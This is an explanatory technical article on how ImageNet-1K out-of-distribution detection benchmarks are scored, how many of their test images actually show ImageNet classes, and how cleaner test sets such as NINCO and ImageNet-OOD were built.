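# Flaws in ImageNet out-of-distribution detection benchmarks and what the detectors estimate

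## What out-of-distribution detection is and how it is scored on ImageNet

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs that belong to none of the classes a classifier was trained on. For example, if a dog-breed classifier receives a photograph of a truck, the detector should flag it so that the system does not label it as a breed. The most popular large-scale image benchmarks use classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

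Two papers from the University of Tübingen make the reported progress on those benchmarks harder to interpret. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) found that most of the test sets in use contain many images that show ImageNet-1K classes. In 2022, Bitterwolf and other co-authors had found that many detectors trained with outlier images estimate the same two probabilities.

An ImageNet-1K classifier ends in 1,000 numbers, one per class. These are the logits, $o_1, \dots, o_{1000}$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

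$$p_c = \frac{e^{o_c}}{\sum_{k} e^{o_k}}$$

The probabilities add up to one whatever the input, so the classifier has no output for "none of these". Given a photograph of a caracal, a wild cat outside the 1,000 classes, it still divides all the probability among 1,000 wrong classes. Sometimes one class gets nearly all of it, because the exponential turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that when a classifier of handwritten digits was fed random noise, the predicted digit got an average probability of 91%.

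For each image, an out-of-distribution detector either accepts the classifier's prediction or rejects the image. When it rejects an image, the system can ask a person, move to a safe state or make no prediction.

Hendrycks and Gimpel asked whether a test example comes from a different distribution than the training data. The ImageNet benchmarks use a more concrete definition, which Bitterwolf and colleagues spell out. An image is in-distribution (ID) if it shows an object of at least one class the classifier learned, even in the background, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. For example, a photograph of a flying fox, an animal missing from ImageNet-1K, is ID if there are oranges behind the animal, because *orange* is one of the classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark suite covering nearly 40 detection methods, separates semantic shift (new classes) from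 covariate shift (the same classes, looking different). Only semantic shift makes an image OOD, so a blurry photograph of a dog is still ID.

### Threshold, FPR and AUROC

Nearly every detector uses a score function $S$ that gives each image a number, which should be higher for ID images than for OOD ones. The detector accepts an image $x$ if $S(x) \geq \tau$ and rejects it otherwise. Researchers set the threshold $\tau$ using only ID images, conventionally so that the detector accepts 95% of them. They then report the false positive rate (FPR), the share of OOD test images that the detector wrongly accepts.

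Ten made-up scores are enough to see how this works:

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID images | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| OOD images | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

With only five ID images, accepting at least 95% of them means accepting all five, which puts $\tau$ at 0.40. Three of the five OOD images score at least that much, so the FPR is 60%. If the detector only had to accept 80% of the ID images, $\tau$ would rise to 0.60 and the FPR would drop to 40%. One hard ID image therefore raises the FPR by 20 points. Because the FPR depends heavily on the worst-scoring few percent of ID images, a gap of a few points between two detectors may come from those images.

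The second standard measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not require a threshold. It equals the probability that a random ID image scores above a random OOD image, with ties counted as half. The table contains 25 such pairs. The ID image at 0.95 scores above all five OOD images, those at 0.90 and 0.80 score above four each, the one at 0.60 scores above three and ties with one, and the one at 0.40 scores above two. The total is 18.5 out of 25, which gives an AUROC of 74%. Random scores would give about 50%, and a perfect detector would give 100%.

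Detectors with similar AUROC can have very different FPR. Huang and Li (2021) compared several detectors on the same classifier in *MOS*, and two of them had AUROCs of 83.8% and 82.7% but FPRs of 54.3% and 71.0%.

FPR figures from different papers are not always comparable. Huang and Li, like Bitterwolf and colleagues, count ID images as the positive class, as above. Zhang and colleagues count OOD images as positive and use scores where higher means more OOD. AUROC is the same under both conventions, but FPR under the second is the share of ID images the detector wrongly rejects at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD images. In the ten-image example, catching all five OOD images requires rejecting every image that scores 0.92 or lower, which includes four of the five ID images. The same detector on the same images then has an FPR of 80%.

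### Four common scores

The oldest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the classifier's confidence in its top class. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline, and it still serves as one:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c p_c$$

It has two known weaknesses. One concerns large sets of classes, where many classes look alike. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, pointed out that a classifier may split its probability among several similar classes when it sees a perfectly ordinary ID image, simply because the exact class is hard to tell. Its confidence is then low, and the detector wrongly rejects the image. Their remedy was to skip the softmax and take the largest logit:

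$$S_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) = \max_c o_c$$

The other weakness is that softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Take a toy classifier with three classes. Logits of (10, 2, 1) and (5, −3, −4) give exactly the same probabilities, with an MSP of 0.9995 each, although the first image excited the network far more than the second. The maximum logit keeps that difference (10 against 5). So does the energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, which uses the denominator of the softmax:

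$$S_{\text{Energy}}(x) = \log \sum_c e^{o_c}$$

Strictly, the energy is the negative of this quantity, but Liu and colleagues flip the sign so that ID images get higher scores. In one of their examples, a classifier trained on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10 gave an ID image a confidence of 1.0 and a picture from a house-number dataset 0.99. The energy scores for the same two images were 11.19 and 7.11.

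The three scores are close relatives. Taking logarithms in the softmax formula gives

$$\log S_{\text{MSP}} = S_{\text{MaxLogit}} - S_{\text{Energy}}$$

and with 1,000 classes the energy score always lies between the maximum logit and the maximum logit plus $\log 1000$, or about 6.9. All three depend on nothing but the logits.

The Mahalanobis distance starts one step earlier in the network. Before the logits, the network computes a list of numbers $h(x)$, the features, and its last layer turns these into logits by a linear map. To build the score, one runs the training images through the network, records the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class, and estimates one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes. The score is minus the squared distance to the nearest class mean:

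$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c \,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance rescales the distance so that a deviation counts less in directions where training features vary more. The original version, in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), also added a small perturbation to the image and combined distances from several layers. Bitterwolf and colleagues use the plain formula on the last feature layer.

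MSP, maximum logit and energy are logit-based scores, and Mahalanobis is a feature-based one. The last layer, which turns features into logits, loses information. A ResNet-50, a common image network, has 2,048 features and 1,000 logits, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. An OOD image may differ from the training images only in those directions, and then no logit-based score can detect it. Feature-based scores are not always better, though. In Huang and Li's comparison, Mahalanobis had a lower FPR than MSP on photographs of textures (52% against 83%) but a higher one on photographs of plants (96% against 64%).

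All four are post-hoc detectors, which use an already trained classifier and need no further training. Some researchers also train their detectors on outliers, images from outside the task that stand in for the unknown inputs the classifier may later receive. The best-known method, Outlier Exposure, trains the classifier to give every class equal probability on these images. Detectors trained on outliers depend largely on an estimate of p(i|x), the probability that an image came from the in-distribution rather than from the training outliers.

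### How ImageNet-1K became the standard

Early work used small images and few classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested MSP on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes). They took OOD images from other datasets, including SUN, a database of scenes. MSP did well, with an AUROC of 95% for CIFAR-10 against SUN.

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues moved to ImageNet-1K in 2019, partly because small benchmarks hid real differences between detectors. On CIFAR-10, the AUROCs of MSP and the maximum logit differed by only 0.14 points. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K and texture photographs as the OOD images, MSP scored 80% and the maximum logit 87%. Huang and Li then tested how the number of classes affects difficulty by training classifiers on random subsets of ImageNet-1K. The average FPR of MSP rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with all 1,000.

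That left much room for improvement, and ImageNet-1K became the usual dataset for developing better detectors. *ICONIC-444* (2026) describes it as the default in-distribution (ID) dataset. The ID test images are nearly always the 50,000 photographs in its validation set, though Zhang and colleagues hold back 5,000 for tuning.

The usual, low-effort way to get OOD images is to go through the class list of an existing dataset, drop the classes that seem to overlap with ImageNet-1K, and sample images from the rest. Huang and Li used four datasets. They picked 110 plant species from iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs. They also picked 50 nature scenes such as *forest* and *iceberg* from SUN and 50 scene categories from Places365, a similar database, and sampled 10,000 images from each of the three datasets. The fourth set was the whole of Textures, which contains photographs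 of patterned surfaces and objects. These four sets became a convention, and *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) still describes them as the standard protocol for detectors built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

Other groups added their own test sets, several drawn from ImageNet-21K, the collection of about 21,000 classes from which ImageNet-1K was selected.

| Test set | Source | How its makers chose the images | Images |
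|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | iNaturalist 2017 | 110 plant species | 10,000 |
| SUN | SUN scene database (397 categories) | 50 nature scenes | 10,000 |
| Places | Places365 scene database | 50 scene categories | 10,000 |
| Textures | Describable textures dataset | all 47 patterns | 5,640 |
| Species | iNaturalist | 1,316 species thought absent from ImageNet-21K | 700,000 |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K | classes outside ImageNet-1K, keeping images that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence | 2,000 |
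| OpenImage-O | OpenImages, test set | images that human labelers marked as OOD | 17,632 |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | ImageNet-21K | classes near ImageNet-1K classes in WordNet | 49,000 |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | ImageNet-21K | classes further away in WordNet | 50,000 |

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a lexical database that arranges words by meaning in a tree. Copies of the sets differ a little. For example, the version of Places that Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected has 9,822 images, and evaluations on Species typically use a sample. Three less common sets were built in much the same way. ImageNet-1K-OOD has 50,000 images from 1,000 random ImageNet-21K classes, COOD is also filtered by class from ImageNet-21K, and 360OpenSet uses the 360 classes that were in the 2010 ImageNet competition but not the 2012 one.

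All of these test sets are large enough to measure the FPR precisely. The FPR is an average of yes-or-no outcomes, so its standard error is at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$ for $n$ OOD images, as Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) work out in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. That is about one percentage point for ImageNet-O, the smallest set in the table, and half a point for a set of 10,000. But adding images reduces only random error. If a fixed share of a test set is mislabeled, the resulting bias in the FPR remains however large the set is.

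Every FPR and AUROC on these sets depends on the assumption that no OOD test image shows an ImageNet-1K class. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that assumption badly wrong for most of the sets they checked. Huang and Li wrote that they curated their four sets so that the concepts would not overlap with ImageNet-1K, but this concerns only the class names, and a photograph labeled *sky* can still show an airliner.

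The ten scores from before show how one such photograph affects the results. If the OOD image that scored 0.92 is the sky with the airliner, the detector was right to accept it, because *airliner* is an ImageNet-1K class, but the benchmark counts this as an error. Removing the image leaves the threshold at 0.40, because only ID images determine it. Two of the four remaining OOD images are still accepted, so the FPR falls from 60% to 50%, and the AUROC rises from 74% to 87.5%. If the photograph stays in, a weaker detector that misses the airliner and scores the image 0.30, with all the other scores unchanged, has an FPR of 40% and looks better than the first detector.

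## How many test images show ImageNet classes

To estimate how common such photographs are, Bitterwolf and colleagues checked by eye 400 random images from each of the widely used test sets for ImageNet-1K objects. They excluded unclear images, at most 6.7% of a sample, and reported the ID images as a share of the rest.

| Test set | Images showing an ImageNet-1K class | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|
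| Places | 59.5% | ±5 points |
| Species | 57.0% | ±5 |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | 53.4% | ±5 |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | 41.6% | ±5 |
| COOD | 38.2% | ±5 |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | ±5 |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9% | ±5 |
| Textures | 25.6% | ±4 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | ±4 |
| Textures, without four overlapping patterns | 20.0% | ±4 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | ±2 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | ±2 |

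The last column follows from the sample size. Places had the most unclear images, about 27 of 400. That leaves 373, of which about 222 showed an ImageNet-1K class. The standard error of a share $p$ estimated from $n$ images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.595 \times 0.405}{373}} \approx 0.025$$

and 1.96 standard errors come to about 5 points. So with 95% confidence the true share for Places lies between roughly 54% and 65%. The other rows use 373 as well, which slightly overstates their error.

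Sampling error is therefore far too small to explain the high shares of ID images in the worst sets. The treatment of unclear images doesn't matter much either. Counting all 27 unclear Places images as OOD gives a share of 55.5%, and counting them all as ID gives 62.3%. Labeling mistakes are harder to bound, because one team judged every image against a list of 1,000 classes, too many to remember. But people are more likely to overlook a small object in the background than to see one that isn't there, so if the table is off, the true shares are probably a little higher.

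Two sets contain few images of ImageNet classes, apparently for different reasons. For OpenImage-O, people judged individual images instead of relying on class lists. The iNaturalist images are photographs of single plant species, so they typically show little else.

SUN is missing from the table, although it is one of the four sets in Huang and Li's convention and papers often report the average over all four. Of the other three, one has almost no ID images, one is about a quarter ID and one is more than half ID. SUN consists of nature scenes, as Places largely does, so it probably has similar problems, but correcting a published average would require measuring SUN's share of ID images.

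### Categorical and incidental contamination

Bitterwolf and colleagues distinguish two ways in which an ID image gets into these sets. In categorical contamination, a class in the source dataset means the same thing as an ImageNet-1K class, or names a part of one. Anybody comparing the two class lists carefully enough could have caught it. Some of their examples:

| Test set | Class in the test set | ImageNet-1K class it overlaps |
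|---|---|---|
| Places | *hayfield* | *hay* |
| Places | *cornfield* | *corn* |
| Places | *lagoon* | *seashore*, *lakeshore* |
| Species | most of the group *Fungi* | *mushroom* |
| Textures | *honeycombed* | *honeycomb* |
| Textures | *cobwebbed* | *spider web* |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark | *rainbow lorikeet* | *lorikeet* |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | *king vulture* | *vulture* |
| ImageNet-O | *pickle* | *cucumber* |
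| 360OpenSet | *organ pipe* | *organ* |

Mushrooms account for many of the Species images that show ImageNet classes, because *Fungi* is the largest of the dataset's ten groups. Choosing species that seemed absent from ImageNet-21K did not exclude mushrooms, because a list can easily include an organism's common name but not its species name.

In incidental contamination, the source class doesn't describe an ImageNet-1K object, but one happens to be in the picture. Examples include the airliner in the photograph labeled *sky*, a plate next to a *table knife*, and a pole beside an otherwise empty desert road. Sometimes a single object belongs to both classes. The Textures class *striped* contains many zebras, which are striped and are also an ImageNet-1K class.

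The two kinds are sometimes hard to tell apart. The Places class *underwater* has no counterpart among the ImageNet-1K class names, so comparing the names would not exclude it. But most of its photographs show a coral reef or a scuba diver, both of which are ImageNet-1K classes.

Textures allows a rough estimate of how much each kind of contamination contributes. Before 2023, the paper that proposed ViM, a feature-based detector, dropped the four patterns whose names overlap with ImageNet-1K: *bubbly*, *honeycombed*, *cobwebbed* and *spiralled*. This only lowered the share of ID images from 25.6% to 20.0%. The remaining patterns are 43/47 of the original set, so their ID images account for 20.0% × 43/47, or about 18 points, of the original 25.6%. On this estimate, more than two thirds of the contamination in Textures was in classes whose names did not overlap with ImageNet-1K.

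### Why filtering by class name fails

Five of the test sets in the first table come from ImageNet-21K, namely ImageNet-O, ImageNet-1K-OOD, COOD and both halves of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. Their makers removed the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes and assumed that everything left was OOD, but between 20% and 53% of the images in each set are ID.

Part of the problem is that ImageNet classes sit at different levels of the WordNet tree. No ImageNet-1K class is an ancestor of another, so those classes are at least nominally separate. But an ImageNet-21K class can be a descendant of an ImageNet-1K class, as *king vulture* is of *vulture*, and then all its images are ID. It can also be an ancestor of one. WordNet puts *German shepherd*, an ImageNet-1K class, under *shepherd dog*, so a set of shepherd dog photographs will contain German shepherds mixed with breeds that may or may not be ImageNet-1K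 classes.

A filter could remove every ImageNet-21K class that is an ancestor or a descendant of an ImageNet-1K class, but it would still miss classes whose position in the WordNet tree does not match what their photographs show. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of *police dog*, which is neither a parent nor a child of any other dog class in WordNet because it names a job rather than a breed. Its images mostly show German shepherds. Similarly, *alley cat* has no parent or child among the cat classes, although any alley cat in a photograph is also one of the cats that ImageNet-1K covers.

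Choosing classes further from ImageNet-1K in the tree does not reduce the share of ID images either. The easy half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark has classes further from ImageNet-1K than the hard half does, yet 53.4% of its images are ID, against 41.6% for the hard half. The gap of about 12 points is more than three times its standard error.

Filtering by class name cannot remove an image that contains an ImageNet-1K object its label doesn't mention, such as a plate. Running a good classifier over the images and discarding those in which it confidently recognizes an ImageNet-1K class would also discard the most useful test images. A photograph that a classifier confidently calls *sea lion* may show a sea lion, or it may show a fur seal, which is not an ImageNet-1K class and is a hard and informative test case. Telling the two apart automatically would require a detector that already solves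 the problem the test set is meant to measure. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that nobody can build a test set that is both clean and challenging without checking the images by hand.

ImageNet-O includes only images that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. This favored hard OOD images, but also ID images that the ResNet-50 classified correctly. ImageNet-O still has the smallest share of ID images among the five sets from ImageNet-21K, at 20.2%, so its makers' other filtering must have removed many of them.

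### Does an object in the background count?

All these numbers depend on the rule that an image is ID if any ImageNet-1K object is visible anywhere in it. That rule is most questionable for the photograph of the flying fox with oranges behind it. Most people would call it a picture of a flying fox, and if images were classified by their main subject, it would be OOD and a detector should reject it.

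Bitterwolf and colleagues' main reason for calling the photograph ID is that counting it as OOD can reward a weaker model. They gave it to two classifiers and applied the MSP detector to each, with a confidence threshold of 38%. A vision transformer, the stronger of the two, recognized the oranges with confidence above the threshold. The weaker ResNet-50 classified the image as a squirrel monkey with confidence below the threshold. If the image counts as OOD, the transformer has made an error and the ResNet-50 is correct, as in the airliner example.

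They also argue that such test sets will not stay reliable as models improve. Even if no current model detects a half-hidden object in the background, a later one may, and an evaluation on these images would then count the improvement as a failure. Finally, they believe existing evaluations already rely on the rule.

There is also a reasonable case against the any-object rule, depending on what the classifier is for. If someone uses it to identify animals in photographs, the answer *orange* is accurate but useless, and a detector that flagged the picture would be more helpful. If the classifier monitors a road, an animal outside the 1,000 classes might walk in front of a traffic light, which is an ImageNet-1K class. Under the any-object rule the detector should accept this image, even though the unfamiliar animal is what matters.

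The rule also makes an image's status depend on small details. Cropping out the oranges changes the photograph from ID to OOD, although its subject stays the same. Because ImageNet includes ordinary classes such as *plate* and *pole*, a large share of indoor and street photographs also become ID.

The older definitions do not settle whether such a photograph is OOD. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark suite by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, lets the meaning of "distribution" depend on the application. For image classification it uses the distribution of labels, so OOD images share no labels with the ID data. The flying fox photograph is therefore OOD if its only label is the one its source dataset gave it, but ID if it can also be labeled *orange*.

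The any-object rule seems better for counting a detector's errors. The classifiers in these benchmarks give a single answer for a whole image without being told which object to classify, so it is odd to penalize an answer that is correct for one of the objects. The main-object rule would make more sense for a system that first locates an object and then classifies it.

This dispute affects only images with an ImageNet-1K object off to the side. Categorical contamination counts under either rule, since a hayfield shows hay and a king vulture is a vulture. The zebra labeled *striped* also counts under both, because it is the main object of its photograph. The figures in the first table are therefore upper limits for anyone who judges by the main object. The published shares are not split by kind, so they don't show how far each would fall. The shares for Species and Places would stay well above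 zero, given the mushrooms in Species and the hay, corn and lagoons in Places.

The choice of rule matters even less for a cleaned test set, in which no image contains an ImageNet-1K object anywhere, because every image is OOD under both rules. But such a set leaves out the flying fox case, in which a new object appears among familiar ones.

It can also be unclear where an ImageNet-1K class ends. Each class has a list of keywords that are supposed to be synonyms but sometimes are not. For example, the class *orangutan* also has the keyword *Pongo pygmaeus*, the scientific name of the Bornean orangutan, so a Sumatran orangutan fits one keyword but not the other. Bitterwolf and colleagues ignored such cases in the 400-image counts to be fair to the makers of the older sets, so they do not inflate the shares.

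### Audits of other benchmarks

Two years earlier, Yang, Wang and colleagues found the same problem in the test sets commonly used with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (*Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2021). They first marked every image from an overlapping class as ID. For example, Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 10,000 test images from 200 ImageNet classes, has six dog breeds and three kinds of cat, which overlap with the CIFAR-10 classes *dog* and *cat*. They then searched the remaining classes by hand for images that showed a CIFAR object under an unrelated label. The two steps found the same two kinds of contamination as in ImageNet-1K, under other names, and checking for overlapping classes alone was again not enough.

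| Test set | Images | Show a CIFAR-10 class | Show a CIFAR-100 class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10,000 | 1,207 (12.1%) | 2,502 (25.0%) |
| LSUN (scenes) | 10,000 | 2 (0.02%) | 2,429 (24.3%) |
| Places365 | 36,500 | 1,305 (3.6%) | 2,727 (7.5%) |

The number of ID images in a test set depends on the classifier's list of classes, and the longer the list, the harder it is to find images that show none of them. The 10,000 LSUN photographs include two ID images when the classes are the ten of CIFAR-10, but 2,429 when they are the hundred of CIFAR-100, which include beds, chairs and couches. For photographs from Places365, the ID share rises from 3.6% with ten classes to 7.5% with a hundred. It reaches 59.5% with a thousand classes in Huang and Li's selection from the same database, though that is a different subset and other people checked it.

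Bitterwolf and colleagues removed ID images from the OOD test sets, which lowers the measured FPR. Yang and colleagues instead moved the ones they found to the ID side, so a detector had to accept them. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and Tiny-ImageNet as the source of OOD images, the FPR of the energy score rose from 1.56% to 50.6%. The FPR of MCD, a method that trains two classifiers to disagree on outlier images, rose from 0.01% to 68.6%.

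They take this to mean that the detectors had learned to recognize which dataset an image came from, through low-level differences such as image processing, and made little use of what it showed. Some arithmetic supports this. A detector that separated CIFAR-10 from Tiny-ImageNet perfectly but could not tell one Tiny-ImageNet image from another would have an FPR of about 54%. The new ID set has 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,207 from Tiny-ImageNet, so accepting 95% of it means accepting 10,647 images. These would include all the CIFAR-10 images and 647 of the 1,207 from Tiny-ImageNet, or 54%. Since the detector couldn't distinguish the Tiny-ImageNet images in the ID set from the OOD images, it would accept about the same share of both. The measured FPRs of 50.6% and 68.6% are in that region.

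Relabeling alone does not explain the whole drop, because the same hypothetical detector would have an AUROC of about 95%, while the real ones had 89% to 90%. The real detectors must also have become worse at separating the CIFAR-10 images from Tiny-ImageNet, or have scored the Tiny-ImageNet cats and dogs below other Tiny-ImageNet images.

This correction became part of standard practice. *OpenOOD* removes 1,207 Tiny-ImageNet images when CIFAR-10 is the ID dataset, and Zhang and colleagues remove 1,203 in the later version of the suite. Practice has changed more slowly for ImageNet. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also removes the 1,203 images from its CIFAR tests. For ImageNet-1K, its two sets of OOD classes that resemble ID classes are NINCO, which Bitterwolf and colleagues checked by hand, and the hard half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark,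 where they had found 41.6% ID images. That is more than three times the 12% contamination that the paper removes from its CIFAR-10 tests.

A benchmark can also be flawed because the data used to build the detector contains the OOD class. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports that a detector tested on scanned documents had an AUROC of 32.6%, far below the 50% that random scores would give. The benchmark treated the class *memo* as OOD, but memos were among the images used to train the classifier and fit the detector. Like the Mahalanobis score, the detector measures how far an input lies from the training data, so it ranked memos as more familiar than the ID test documents. When Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the classifier, the AUROC on the same class rose to 91.1%.

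Balachandran turned this into a test for other benchmarks. A simple linear classifier sees the ID and OOD labels, while two ordinary detectors see only ID data. If the classifier's AUROC is at least 95% and the better detector's is below 65%, the OOD class has probably leaked into the data used for fitting. This is because a classifier with the labels can easily separate a class that was in the training data, but a detector without them has trouble telling it from ID data. On 52 artificial cases, the test caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean controls. On 24 standard pairings of a CIFAR classifier with another dataset, it raised one alarm, for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which Balachandran attributes to the similarity of the two datasets and not to a leak.

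That result clears the standard image benchmarks of this particular mistake, but not of others. Balachandran points out that the leak is in the data used for fitting, while the contamination found by Bitterwolf and colleagues is in the test images. The test is a poor check for that contamination. For example, one of the 24 pairings treats STL-10 as OOD for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, although the two datasets share nine of their ten classes, so most of STL-10 is ID by the any-object rule. The test did not flag this pairing, because the better detector reached AUROCs of 77% and 80% on the two networks, well above the 65% cutoff. Since the two datasets mostly show the same kinds of things, the detector is presumably reacting to how the photographs look, which is covariate shift, and under this pairing that counts as success.

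## How clean test sets were built

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that a test set can be both clean and challenging only if people check every image by hand, so they built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") that way. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and none should show an ImageNet-1K object. Two other groups have since built clean sets from ImageNet's own images, and a third group photographed its own objects instead.

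### Checking every image: NINCO

Building a clean test set first required deciding which images belong to each ImageNet-1K class. ImageNet's makers searched the web for variations of each class's keywords, and people then confirmed that the photographs fit the class definition. A photograph could therefore get into a class by fitting only one of its keywords, as a Sumatran orangutan does with the class *orangutan*. For NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues applied the strictest standard and counted an image as OOD only if it fit no keyword of any class, so the test set excludes Sumatran orangutans.

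They decided what a keyword covers by consulting WordNet's definitions, dictionaries and, in hard cases, Wikipedia. These definitions sometimes made an animal eligible for the test set. For example, a northern elephant seal looks a lot like a sea lion, which is an ImageNet-1K class, but it is OOD because it lacks the external ears that sea lions have.

They then chose 64 source classes:

| Source | Classes |
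|---|---|
| Species | 35 |
| Flickr and other websites, newly collected | 8 |
| Food-101 (photographs of dishes) | 7 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 4 |
| MYNURSINGHOME (indoor objects) | 4 |
| Places | 3 |
| iNaturalist, newly collected | 2 |
| ImageNet-21K | 1 |

More than half of NINCO's classes come from Species, where 57% of the sampled images were ID. A contaminated collection is still a good source if someone chooses the classes carefully and removes the ID images. One of NINCO's classes is *sky*, which was also the label on the airliner image.

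Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for classes that were varied, hard and free of categorical contamination. They did not sample classes at random, because nobody has a list of everything a classifier might be shown. Many of the chosen classes have a close counterpart in ImageNet-1K. For example, networks often mistake the Galápagos fur seal for a sea lion, the cat-faced spider for a barn spider and donuts for bagels.

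Finally, they inspected every image. Since nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, the screen showed the five classes that a vision transformer (ViT) ranked as most likely for the image. They removed an image if any ID object was even partly visible, or if they couldn't tell whether one was. They also removed images that didn't show the OOD object itself, such as iNaturalist's many photographs of animal tracks and remains. They generally trusted iNaturalist's species names, which experts curate, and checked the labels from other sources themselves. Dataset makers usually give this work to crowd workers or students, but the authors did all of it so that the same people could research each difficult case and decide similar cases consistently.

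Showing people the ViT's five guesses may have left a small bias. The guesses help most with objects the ViT recognizes, so any ID object left in the test set is more likely to be one the ViT missed. Such an image would favor a weaker detector, as the image of the sky with the airliner does, but this probably happens much less often here because people also looked at every image.

NINCO also comes with the 2,715 images that remained after Bitterwolf and colleagues cleaned 400-image samples from eleven older test sets. They recommend that anyone who reports results on an older set also report them on its cleaned sample. These samples are small, ranging from 383 images for the iNaturalist plants down to 151 for the easy half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, according to Rozumnyi and colleagues. With 151 images, the standard error of the FPR can reach 4 percentage points.

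The sizes also suggest that unclear images were more common than the maximum of 6.7% per sample that Bitterwolf and colleagues reported. If the easy half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark had 151 OOD images and an ID share of 53.4%, it had 173 ID images, which makes 324 clear images in all. Assuming they sampled 400, the other 76, or 19%, were unclear. Counting all of those as OOD would lower the ID share to 43%, and counting them all as ID would raise it to 62%. The set is badly contaminated either way, but this uncertainty is larger than the sampling error of 5 points.

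The other addition is a group of 17 "unit tests", each with 400 synthetic images that any decent detector should reject. Some are plain black, white or grey, as a camera might produce if it broke or its lens was covered. The files copy the sizes and formats of random ImageNet images. A detector fails a test if its FPR exceeds 10%, and Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest reporting the number of failed tests separately from the results on photographs, because an average would hide them. If a detector accepted 20% of all single-color images, which would be alarming, adding them to NINCO as a 65th class would raise its mean FPR by at most 0.3 points. Tests that look redundant can still give different results, since some detectors mostly pass the test with single-color images but fail completely on black.

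### Staying inside ImageNet: ImageNet-OOD

NINCO's photographs come from places such as iNaturalist and Flickr, and people collected them for other purposes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, object that this can bring in a hidden covariate shift. A detector may then get credit for noticing the style of the photographs, as the detectors tested on CIFAR seem to have done. (These authors, at Princeton, are not the Yang and colleagues who audited the CIFAR test sets.)

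Their solution was to take the OOD images from ImageNet-21K, which ImageNet's makers collected with the same procedure as ImageNet-1K. The result has 31,807 images in 637 classes. ImageNet-21K is also where five of the contaminated test sets came from, so most of the work went into deciding which classes to leave out:

1. They removed the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes and all their ancestors and descendants in WordNet. *Frozen dessert* had to go, for example, because it is an ancestor of *ice cream*.
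2. They removed everything under *organism*. WordNet sorts living things partly by biology and partly by everyday categories, and the two don't connect properly. *Herbivore* includes photographs of cattle, but WordNet does not place it above the cattle class. This step should also get rid of *police dog* and *alley cat*, which a filter on ancestors and descendants misses.
3. They compared the remaining classes with ImageNet-1K by eye and dropped those that people can't reliably tell apart. A viola looks like a violin unless the two are side by side, so ImageNet's labelers will have put some violins among the violas.
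4. They removed classes that a broad reading of an ImageNet-1K class would include. If a classifier knows only *dog* and *vehicle*, it may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, and it is then unclear whether a cat is a new class or just an unusual animal. For each ImageNet-1K class they used WordNet to find the broadest category that still separates it from the others, and treated that category as ID.
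5. They looked at the 1,000 remaining images that were most similar to ImageNet-1K validation images, according to the features of a ResNet-50, and removed the ones they couldn't distinguish.

The first two steps left 5,074 candidate classes, and comparing each with all 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes in the third step would have taken about five million comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore compared each ImageNet-1K class only with its sister classes, those with the same direct parent in WordNet. The sisters of *microwave*, for example, include *food processor*, *ice maker* and *oven*. This restriction left 2,874 candidate classes and 13,831 pairs to compare.

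The shortcut assumes that classes far apart in WordNet rarely look alike, which isn't always true. An aqualung is a piece of diving equipment, so WordNet puts it far from *scuba diver*, but nearly every photograph of one shows a scuba diver wearing it. The aqualung class was caught only in the last step.

Selecting the classes for ImageNet-OOD took 20 hours, and the final review took 6 hours. Twenty hours for 13,831 pairs is about 5 seconds per pair. Six hours for all 31,807 images would be 0.7 seconds per image, so most images outside the 1,000 closest probably got no individual check. Rozumnyi and colleagues describe both NINCO and ImageNet-OOD as sets whose makers inspected every image, which seems to overstate the checking done for ImageNet-OOD.

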